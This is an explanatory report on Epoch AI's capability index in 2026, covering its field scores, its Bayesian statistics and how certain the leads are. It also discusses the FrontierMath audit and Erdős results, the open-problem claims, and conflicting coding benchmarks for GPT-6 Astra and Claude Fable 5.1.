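Under the old rule, a model could qualify with results that barely measured its capability. If a model scores 98% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives a capability of 189. At 99%, it gives 196. That one percentage point, which might come from a single question or luck, raises the estimate by as much as half a year of progress at the frontier. At 100%, there is no finite best estimate without the penalty term, because a higher capability always brings the predicted score closer to the actual one.

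Similarly, a model that scores 0% could be slightly or far too weak for the test. The general index includes dozens of other benchmarks that reduce the effect of such a result, but a single field may have no others.

The slope determines how much capability the new range covers. The two values that *A benchmark is a sensor* gives for FrontierMath Tier 4 are enough to draw the whole curve, which rises from 5% to 95% between about 147 and 176. That is roughly two years of progress for the best models, in line with Epoch's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

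The new rule is likely to matter most in mathematics. Epoch's model pages list a best score of 100% on both FrontierMath Tier 4 and OTIS Mock AIME, compared with 83% on SWE-bench Verified. MirrorCode is close to its limit too, at 98%. If Epoch's own result for Astra on Tier 4 is close to the 97.6% OpenAI reported, Astra needs two other mathematics benchmarks to qualify under the December rule.

The rule for field scores is still looser than the rule for the general index, which requires four scores between 10% and 90%. A field score requires only two usable results, and these can be close to the limits. Field scores are therefore likely to be less stable than general ones.

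### Claude models in May 2026

Barry applied the field scores to Anthropic's models in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (15 May 2026). The analysis included every Claude model with at least two benchmarks in each field. In most generations, up to the most recent, Claude's SWE-ECI was higher than its general ECI and its Math-ECI was lower. The gap in mathematics seemed to be closing, as the Math-ECI of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was within one point of their general ECI, closer than for earlier models.

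Results on individual benchmarks show the same development. The table combines Epoch's figures for four Claude models and four competitors, all more recent than the May analysis. The column "ECI implied by Tier 4" uses the curve from *A benchmark is a sensor* to convert each FrontierMath result into a capability score. This score is a rough stand-in for a Math-ECI, based on a single test.

| Model | General ECI | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ECI implied by Tier 4 | SWE-bench Verified |
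|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 148 | 2% | 143 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 152 | 5% | 147 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 156 | 27% | 157 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 157 | 32% | 158 | 83% |
| OpenAI model of October 2025 | 151 | 20% | 155 | |
| OpenAI model of December 2025 | 157 | 46% | 161 | |
| OpenAI model of March 2026 | 160 | 59% | 163 | |
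| Google model of February 2026 | 156 | 27% | 157 | 76% |

The two Claude models from 2025 are about five points below their general ECI on this measure. The two from 2026 are within about a point of theirs, as Barry found with the full Math-ECI. Most of the change came between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the Tier 4 score rose from 5% to 27% between those two models, while the SWE-bench Verified score rose only from 77% to 79%. The size of the 2025 gap is uncertain because scores of 2% and 5% are at the flat end of the curve.

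Anthropic's Math-ECI had caught up with its general ECI, but Anthropic still trailed OpenAI in mathematics. The three OpenAI models each have a Math-ECI three or four points above their general ECI. Opus 4.7 and the OpenAI model of December 2025 both have a general ECI of 157, but the OpenAI model solved 46% of the Tier 4 problems and Opus 4.7 solved 32%. Astra's Math-ECI is four points above its general score, which fits the pattern of the earlier OpenAI models.

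In software engineering, Opus 4.7 still has the highest SWE-bench Verified score that Epoch lists, at 83%, although 29 models now have a higher general ECI. This may be partly because Epoch lists no result on this test for several OpenAI models. Fable 5.1 continued Claude's lead in this field, and in September its SWE-ECI was three points above its general ECI.

"Underperforms" in Barry's title means only relative to a model's own general score, so a Claude model could be better at mathematics than most of its competitors and still count as underperforming. The two halves of the finding are also partly linked, because strong software results raise a model's general ECI, which makes its mathematics look weaker in comparison.

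However, that link can hold even when the weakness is outside mathematics. Opus 4.6 and the Google model of February 2026 have the same general ECI, 156, and the same score on Tier 4, 27%. Opus 4.6 scored 33% on MirrorCode, and the Google model scored 9%. The Google model led on chess puzzles, 51% to 21%, and on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, 74% to 47%. By early 2026, Claude's strength in programming was offset mostly by weaknesses outside mathematics.

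## April to August 2026: leads of one or two points, and how certain they are

Around the time of Barry's May analysis, new models began to take the record on the general index every month or two, by margins of a point or two. By contrast, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led the index for roughly a year. Mantell and Stewart reported in July 2026 that no later model had led for as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with just over three months in first place.

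OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the record in April 2026. In June, Epoch first scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161, one point ahead of the next model. No Anthropic model had led in over a year. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rolled out over the summer, had 162 in Lee's September report. If records count from a model's release, Fable 5.1 then led for one day, with 164, before Astra came out.

Some of this turnover comes from the pace of progress. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by a point about every 26 days, so new leaders would appear often even if Epoch could measure capability perfectly. But small errors also matter more than they used to, because a two-point error in the summer of 2026 could change which model was in first place. For the period before April 2024, Ho and colleagues found a pace of 0.35 units a year, or about 8 ECI points. At that pace, a two-point error in GPT-4's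 score would have changed the length of its lead by about three months.

### Claude Fable 5's wide interval

Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 ran from 156 to 169, a range of 13 points, or about eleven months of progress at the frontier. It included the scores of Fable 5's closest rivals and the 166 that Astra scored three months later.

New models often have wide intervals because few testers have run them yet. A model needs only four usable results to get a score, so one unusual result can have a large effect. Fable 5's interval also extended further above its score of 161 (8 points) than below it (5 points), probably because of results near the maximum. Such results show that a model is at least fairly capable but don't tightly limit estimates of how capable it might be.

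If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval 13 points wide corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a one-point lead is a quarter of a standard deviation. Even if the rival's score had been exact, the probability that Fable 5 was ahead would have been only about 60%. The June record was therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, though it was good evidence that the two companies were close.

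### The change to a Bayesian model

Epoch's older intervals did not directly give the probability that one model was better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe the older method as frequentist in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. In frequentist statistics, a 90% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated studies. Álvarez and Barry (2026) wrote in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch replaced the method because the new one justifies its uncertainty estimates better and allows direct comparisons between models.

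Barry, an independent statistical consultant who had written a series of posts about the index, joined Epoch on 25 May 2026 to manage it, according to *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* (2026). Barry's Bayesian version of the index was public before Epoch used one for its official scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab was already following Barry's version when it built its four-axis model in late August.

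The method officially changed on 4 November, the date Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives for Álvarez and Barry's report, so the September scores come from the old method. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. That is small on a scale where GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but as large as Fable 5's lead in June. If the top models' scores all moved by the same amount, their order would have stayed the same.

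#### Priors

A Bayesian model starts with priors, which are probability distributions for the unknown quantities before any data come in, and updates them with the data to produce a posterior distribution. Epoch AI's priors treat every value of capability and difficulty from −50 to 50 on an internal scale as equally likely. If a typical slope is about 0.1 per ECI point, that range covers roughly 1,000 ECI points, so the prior has almost no influence on the estimate for an AI model with a reasonable number of results.

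The priors do not account for the strength of a new flagship's predecessor. This keeps assumptions about who should be ahead out of the ranking, but leaves wide intervals for new models. The Policy Lab made the opposite choice for its four axes.

Epoch uses a hierarchical prior for slopes. The program estimates from all the benchmarks how much slopes usually vary, and keeps the estimate for a benchmark with little data fairly close to the typical value. The starting assumption is loose, since about 90% of slopes lie between 0.44 and 2.3 times the typical one at the central value of Epoch's prior.

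#### The error model

The old fit minimized squared differences, so it treated a miss of 5 percentage points the same way whether the expected score was 50% or 98%. Real scores have less room to vary near the limits. The new model therefore describes them with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and σ_b is the noise of benchmark b, the standard deviation of an actual score is

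2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

At an expected score of 50%, this equals σ_b, and it shrinks towards 0 as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. Each benchmark has its own σ_b, so an erratic benchmark has less influence on the scores than a consistent one. Before the fit, Epoch assumes that a typical benchmark's noise is around 10 percentage points, with a 90% range from about 4 to 23.

The table gives approximate figures for how this affects a capability estimate from a single benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a σ_b of 10 percentage points.

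| Expected score | Standard deviation of the score | Error in capability, new model | Error in capability if noise were 10 points everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 4 ECI points | 4 ECI points |
| 80% | 8 points | 5 ECI points | 6 ECI points |
| 95% | 4.4 points | 9 ECI points | 21 ECI points |

A score near the maximum is still less informative than one in the middle, but it gives more information under the new statistical model than it did under least squares. This matters for the strongest AI models, which have many such scores.

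The new error model also has difficulty with perfect scores, because the beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1. Epoch AI therefore changes a score of 100% to 99.9% before the fit. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticised the index for depending on this choice of cutoff. On the benchmark in the table, the best fit for a result of 99.9% is a capability about 44 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If Epoch changed perfect scores to 99% instead, the best fit would be about 36 points above, and with 99.99% it would be about 49. A model's other results reduce the effect, but the ECI score of a model with several perfect results could still change noticeably. This criticism doesn't apply to the September ranking, which predates the new error model.

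### How draws give the probability of a lead

Epoch can't write the posterior as a simple formula, because it covers hundreds of unknown quantities at once. Instead, a program produces many posterior draws, the same kind that Epoch uses for the intervals of the field scores. Each draw includes a capability for every model, and values that fit the data better turn up more often. A model's published ECI is its mean capability over all the draws, and its 90% interval comes from the same draws.

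Epoch runs four separate sequences of 1,000 draws and checks that they agree. It also requires the combined draws to be equivalent to at least 400 independent draws for every quantity it estimates. At that minimum, a probability of 72% would have a sampling error of about 2 percentage points.

The probability that model A is ahead of model B is the share of draws in which A has the higher capability. Five invented draws illustrate this.

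| Draw | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 161 | A |
| 2 | 165 | 163 | A |
| 3 | 166 | 167 | B |
| 4 | 167 | 163 | A |
| 5 | 169 | 166 | A |
| Mean | 166 | 164 | |

A is ahead in four of the five draws, so the probability that it leads is 80%. The draws contain more information than the two ranges because they show which values occur together. When A is low, B tends to be low as well. The ranges alone, 163 to 169 and 161 to 167, overlap for most of their length and could make the models seem indistinguishable.

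Real scores probably have such correlated errors too. If two models took the same test and Epoch AI underestimates its difficulty, both scores come out too low. Epoch AI also rescales every draw so that two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, keep the same scores and therefore have no uncertainty. Any error in the distance between them stretches or compresses the whole scale, which shifts all the models above GPT-5 in the same direction.

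Bogaart and colleagues report that in the November fit, Astra had a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's score was 169 by then, so neither figure applies to the September gap.

Even the 99% posterior probability depends on Epoch's choice of benchmarks and on the assumption that a single dimension is enough to describe capability. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which uses other tests and weights, put Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra in September. The 99% means that Astra is very likely ahead on the ability Epoch's benchmarks measure, which may not be the ability a particular user needs.

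### 166 against 164

Lee's headline figures have no intervals, and Epoch's direct probabilities began with the November fit. The certainty of the September lead therefore has to come from an assumption about the errors. If they are normal, the probability that the leading model is really ahead is

Φ(d / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂))

Here d is the gap between the two scores, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Φ converts the result into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to 50%. The table applies the formula to Astra's two-point general lead and to Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software engineering, assuming both models have equally wide intervals. The widest interval, 6.5 points either way, has the same total width as Fable 5's interval in June.

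| 90% interval of each score | General lead (2 points), no correlation | General lead, correlation 0.75 | Software lead (3 points), no correlation | Software lead, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 88% | 99% | 96% | over 99% |
| ±4 points | 72% | 88% | 81% | 96% |
| ±6.5 points | 64% | 76% | 70% | 86% |

Astra is more likely than not to be the leader in every case, but the probability ranges from under two thirds to near certainty. If the intervals are ±4 points and the errors in the scores are uncorrelated, two equally capable models would score 2.7 points apart on average, which is more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. With a correlation of 0.75, that average would be half as large.

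Epoch's November figure of 99% helps narrow the range. If Fable 5.1 was three or four points behind Astra in that fit, this implies that the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 to 1.7 points. With the same standard deviation, a two-point lead gives a probability of 88% to 94%. The September estimate was probably less precise, since Astra had been out for less than two weeks and had fewer results.

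Rounding adds a little more doubt, because scores reported as 166 and 164 could be barely more than one point apart or almost three. Astra was probably ahead in September, and 80% to 90% seems a reasonable estimate of the probability. The case for Astra was much stronger than the case for Fable 5 in June, but treating its first place as settled would have been overconfident.

### 164 against 167 in software engineering

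Fable 5.1's lead on the SWE-ECI was a point larger but not necessarily more certain, because the errors are probably larger too. A field score uses far fewer results than the overall score and depends more on which tests are available. Its errors may also be less correlated across models, especially if the two models took different software tests.

Suppose the general scores have intervals of ±2 points and the software scores ±4, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.75 on both. Astra's two-point general lead would then be 99% certain and Fable 5.1's three-point software lead 96%. If the software errors were uncorrelated, the certainty of Fable 5.1's lead would fall to 81%. Fable 5.1's lead could therefore be less certain than Astra's even though it is larger.

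However, Barry had found that earlier Claude models usually did better in software engineering than their general scores suggested. Fable 5.1's software lead fits that pattern, so it is more believable than a three-point lead with no such history. The formula leaves this out because it uses only the two scores and their errors.

### Why old scores change

Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result for one model can change the score of another. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and an estimated difficulty of 160. An older model scored 60% on it, which implies a capability of 164. A new model's other results suggest a capability of 170, so it should score 73%, but it scores only 65%. The fit can account for part of this gap by raising the benchmark's difficulty to, say, 162. The older model's 60% now implies a capability of 166, although nobody has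 retested it.

In practice the older model's other benchmarks would limit the change. But Epoch often adds data. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had begun tracking 13 more benchmarks, seven of which also feed into the index. Each new benchmark can add results for existing models and allow a more direct comparison between models that had few tests in common.

A change in an anchor has a broader effect. GPT-5 always stays at 150, so if new results make it look weaker, the other models' scores have to move instead. Suppose new results lower GPT-5's underlying estimate by the equivalent of one point and leave the estimates for all other models unchanged. The distance between the anchors shrinks by 5%, and Epoch has to stretch it back to 20 points. A model at 166 rises to 167.9 and a model at 164 rises to 165.8, so the gap between them barely changes. Epoch AI says it may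 also revisit the anchor values as it adds models and benchmarks.

Comparing scores from different months can make a revision look like progress. Fable 5's score of 161 dates from June and Sol's 162 from September. That one-point difference is smaller than the three-point rise in Astra's score between mid-September and early November. Only scores from the same fit can show whether Fable 5 or Sol was ahead.

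## September 2026: Astra's record in mathematics

Astra's Math-ECI of 170 was a record, but like the other September scores, it was published without an uncertainty interval. How far the score can be trusted depends largely on FrontierMath, which supplies two of the index's few mathematics benchmarks that are hard enough to test the strongest models. Astra solved almost every problem in Tier 4, the harder of the two. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the answers to some of its problems, and Epoch corrected a large part of the benchmark three months before Astra came out.

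### How FrontierMath works

Mathematicians write the problems specifically for FrontierMath, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them unpublished so that models cannot learn the solutions from the internet. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a specialist needs several hours for a typical FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest.

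The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. A program grades the answer, giving one point if it is correct and zero otherwise. The model can run Python code while it works. It must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the conversation ends at one million.

This makes grading easy and objective, but a model can get credit without proving its answer. Expert reviewers check that shortcuts and pattern matching generally won't work, as Epoch AI explained when it introduced the benchmark. Even so, a model that correctly extrapolates a pattern from small cases gets full marks, though a mathematician would not accept that as a solution.

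### The 2026 audit

Outsiders can't find mistakes in an answer key they never see, and Epoch AI underestimated the number of errors in FrontierMath. Its early second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. By 11 May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the final figure was 42%.

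Epoch released the corrected benchmark, version 2, on 12 June 2026. The original sizes in the table come from the wiki systems-analysis.ru.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

An error in the answer key usually lowers scores, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose for all models after the corrections, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. The errors had therefore made all the models look weaker without favouring any one of them by much.

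The audit also casts doubt on what Epoch concluded from the old version. By October 2025, AI models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch thought that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Some of that 20% probably had wrong reference answers, so correct answers would have been marked wrong.

### Astra's 98% on Tier 4

OpenAI's launch table gives version 2 scores for five models. Two of the 43 Tier 4 problems are public. Epoch tests models on the other 41, so each score can be converted into a number of problems solved. The last column again uses the curve from *A benchmark is a sensor*.

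| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved, of 41 | ECI implied by Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | 180 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 | 171 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 | 171 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | about 34 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 167 |

Each score is the model's best across effort settings. The GPT models ran either in OpenAI's research environment or through its API. OpenAI's post does not say who ran the Tier 4 test. Epoch was probably involved, since the scores are consistent with a set of 41 problems and OpenAI has access to only some of those problems.

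A model's score can depend greatly on who runs the test. In early 2025, OpenAI announced two FrontierMath scores for its o3-mini model, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's own run gave 11%, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The commenter guessed that the higher score came from some combination of extra computing power, tools and majority voting, and was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

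Astra solved four more problems than Fable 5.1. If Astra also solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did, and the two models were equally strong, there would be a one in eight chance of either model winning all four by luck. Results also vary between runs. In 2025, Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro twice on the original Tier 4, under somewhat different conditions. It solved six problems each time, but only four were the same.

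The table also shows that OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in mathematics was not continuous. Earlier OpenAI models did much better on Tier 4 than Claude models of similar general capability. But Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that Fable 5 led the tier in June 2026 with 88%. Sol did not catch up over the summer, and OpenAI regained the lead with Astra.

On 22 September, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved.

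### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. A developer with the answers could train on them or use them to choose between versions of a model, and either would raise the model's score on those problems.

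Epoch has responded by disclosing the funding and the access, and by keeping the withheld problems as a check. It removed seven private problems for version 2, so at least 13 of the 20 withheld ones should remain. Astra missed only one problem in the whole tier, so it solved at least 92% of the withheld ones (12 of 13), even if the one it missed was among them. This assumes that the score covers all 41 problems and that Epoch has not given OpenAI any more of the withheld ones since 2025.

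Access to the answers therefore can't explain Astra's high score, but it could explain some of its lead over Fable 5.1, which missed five problems. If OpenAI had all five, Fable 5.1 did at least as well as Astra on the rest. If all five were withheld from OpenAI, Fable 5.1 solved 8 of the 13 withheld problems, and Astra's lead on unseen problems was larger than the overall scores suggest.

### Why 98% leaves the Math-ECI uncertain

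Near the top of the Tier 4 curve, a single problem changes the implied capability a lot. If Astra had missed one more problem, its implied capability would have been 176 instead of 180. If it had solved all 41, the result would have set no upper limit on its capability. For Fable 5.1, one more correct answer would have added only about a point.

The gap between the two models is just as unstable. On Tier 4 alone it is about 8 points, but it would have been less than 4 if Astra had missed one more problem and Fable 5.1 had solved one more.

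The Tier 4 result also implies a much higher capability than the 170 Lee reported. On this curve, a model at 170 should solve about 35 of the 41 problems, and Astra solved 40. Epoch's September fit may have given Tier 4 a different curve, or Epoch may have used a lower score from its own run. Otherwise, Astra's other mathematics results must have lowered the estimate. In that case, the 170 depends mainly on the few tests where Astra still had room to improve, which might include ProofBench and Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath.

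Astra's Tier 4 score is therefore reasonable evidence that it was the strongest of these models in mathematics, but poor evidence that its Math-ECI was 170 rather than 166 or 175.

### Announced results on open problems

The best models can solve nearly all of Epoch's hardest problems with known answers, so evidence about which is strongest increasingly has to come from unsolved problems. OpenAI announced solutions to ten such problems on 1 August 2026, a month before it released Astra. According to SiliconANGLE, the subjects include sphere packing in high dimensions, error-correcting codes, the complexity of arithmetic circuits and a problem that bears on lattice cryptography. The proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The mathematician Daniel Litt said "It's a big deal," as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves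 Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI added two results on the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. For unusually large gaps, Astra improved a term in a bound that had stood for more than 80 years.

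These achievements show that Astra can contribute to research, but not that it is better than its rivals. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) points out that Anthropic and Google have reported advances too. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

Announced successes also don't show how often a model fails. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. OpenAI did not disclose how many it had tried, how much human guidance Astra received or what the failed attempts cost.

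### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch first tried to supply this missing denominator with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a fixed list of unsolved problems launched in January 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* credits a grant from Schmidt Sciences, so this benchmark does not have the tiers' funding problem. Mathematicians helped sort the problems by significance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch also wants to see whether AI can develop new theory, because even the most impressive AI results up to July 2026 applied known techniques.

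The solution to each problem is a specific object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. Most open problems can't take this form because they require a proof of a general statement. The checking programs also have faults, and in July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their checkers would not reliably have recognised a correct solution. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

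The first solution is little evidence of which developer leads. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained it from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, on a problem Epoch had rated "moderately interesting". Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that when Epoch then tried the problem in its own harness, GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve it at least some of the time.

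### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch announced a more demanding test on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In August, 652 of them were still open. The problems vary widely in difficulty, and many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. For this reason, Bloom had criticised using the whole collection to measure AI progress.

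For the new benchmark, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Each had to be one whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the procedure in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The model receives a conjecture in Lean and has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program then rebuilds the proof from scratch and checks that it proves the exact statement without added assumptions. The formal statements could still misrepresent a problem. Fifty came from an existing Google DeepMind library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which AI had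 translated into Lean.

Epoch tested five models. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra also produced a solution to problem 1, but Epoch did not count it because it went over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so Epoch metered its spending at Sol's prices, which were about half as high. When Epoch later recalculated the costs, the solution came to $405.

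Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Conjecture in brief | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of a set of whole numbers have different sums, its largest member must be at least a fixed fraction of 2 to the power of the set's size | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
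| 74 | Some graphs need infinitely many colours although each finite part is as close to two-colourable as one likes | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n numbers together have far more than log n different prime factors | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every rational exponent from 1 up to 2 describes how many edges a graph can have while avoiding some particular bipartite graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

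These five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra failed in 172 further attempts on most of the other problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes that AI breakthroughs at this level are "real but still fairly uncommon".

### How strongly the Erdős results support Astra's lead

The difference between two solutions and none is small, because a model that fails on all 68 conjectures could still have a true success rate of about 4%, higher than the 3% Astra achieved.

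The repeated attempts greatly strengthen the evidence for Astra's advantage on problems 74 and 126, which is unlikely to be luck. After the benchmark run, Astra solved the two problems again in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300. Eight successes in eight attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 69%. A model with a 69% success rate and one attempt at each problem would fail both only about 10% of the time, yet all four other models failed both. This calculation treats the two problems as equally hard and does not account for the changes in set-up.

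OpenAI's access to FrontierMath answers does not explain Astra's performance either, because in August nobody had a solution to any of these problems. Sol could use nearly twice as many tokens for the same money, so the budget did not favour Astra. The choice of problems may even have counted against Astra, because OpenAI's ten August results included several Erdős problems and Bloom could choose only from those still open.

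A more serious difficulty is that the test requires skill in Lean as well as mathematics. An OpenAI model's proof on the unit distance problem, another of Erdős's questions, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. Fable 5.1 could have found a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it. It leads on Epoch's software tests, so it is unlikely to be weak at coding in general, but Lean differs a good deal from ordinary programming.

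The Erdős results are thus better evidence than the Tier 4 score that Astra led Fable 5.1 in mathematics in September. They can't measure the size of its lead, since four of the five models scored zero, and they cover only the areas of mathematics that interested Erdős.

They are also becoming harder to repeat with newer models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. For every model Epoch had tested by then, the training data ended in June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions existed. Later models may have been trained on the published proofs, so Epoch plans to compare them only on problems still unsolved when their training data ended.

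## September 2026: Astra's software engineering scores, and why tests disagree

OpenAI and Epoch agreed that Astra was the strongest model in mathematics but disagreed about software engineering. OpenAI launched it as "the best model for software engineering to date". About two weeks later, Lee scored it at 164 on the SWE-ECI, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Other testers also disagreed, and one changed its ranking within a week although neither model had changed.

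### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI's launch table has six rows for coding. The last column here shows the best of the other models in the table.

| Test | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | Claude Opus 5, 52.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% |
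| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% |
| OpenAI's database migration tasks | 63.9% | 57.8% | Claude Fable 5, 50.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 |

Astra beat Fable 5.1 on all five tests that have results for both. But another Anthropic model beat Astra in three of the six rows of OpenAI's table, so the table doesn't fully support OpenAI's claim.

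The tests cover different kinds of work. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done at a computer's command line. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 problems in five programming languages and tests whether a model can add features to existing software. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE's problems are harder to diagnose and need more code than those of the older SWE-bench family. Datacurve takes the problems from private code, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

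FrontierCode seems to reward code that works and that a project would accept. For this test, OpenAI added an instruction telling Astra to write "clean, mergeable code" without needless test files or unrelated changes. OpenAI says it did not optimize the instruction for the test and that Astra gets a similar one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. But Astra leads Fable 5.1 by less than a point on the Extended set, and the instruction could account for that lead. The database migration tasks are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't check those results.

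Astra's largest lead over Fable 5.1 is on DeepSWE, but the gap of 6.7 percentage points amounts to only seven or eight of the 113 problems. With a single attempt per problem, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash came within 0.3 points of Astra on DeepSWE, although it completed only a third as many tasks on Terminal-Bench. All six models in OpenAI's table scored between 67% and 74%, so the test barely separates them. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu objects to people citing DeepSWE to "prove" that their favourite model is better than someone else's.

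### Which tests an index includes

On 3 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a three-point lead over Astra on its Coding Agent Index, which combines several programming tests. Six days later, the two models were tied.

| Model | 3 September | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 55 |

All four scores fell, which suggests that Artificial Analysis had made the index harder, most likely by replacing an older version of Terminal-Bench with version 4.0. It made that change in its broader Intelligence Index, which still contained version 2.1 in early September, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* shows. Fable 5.1 lost its lead there too. It had been ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61, but on 9 September both models had 53. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a comparison on the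 small French site Le Recul, points out that articles declaring a 66 to 61 win for Anthropic relied on an outdated version of that index.

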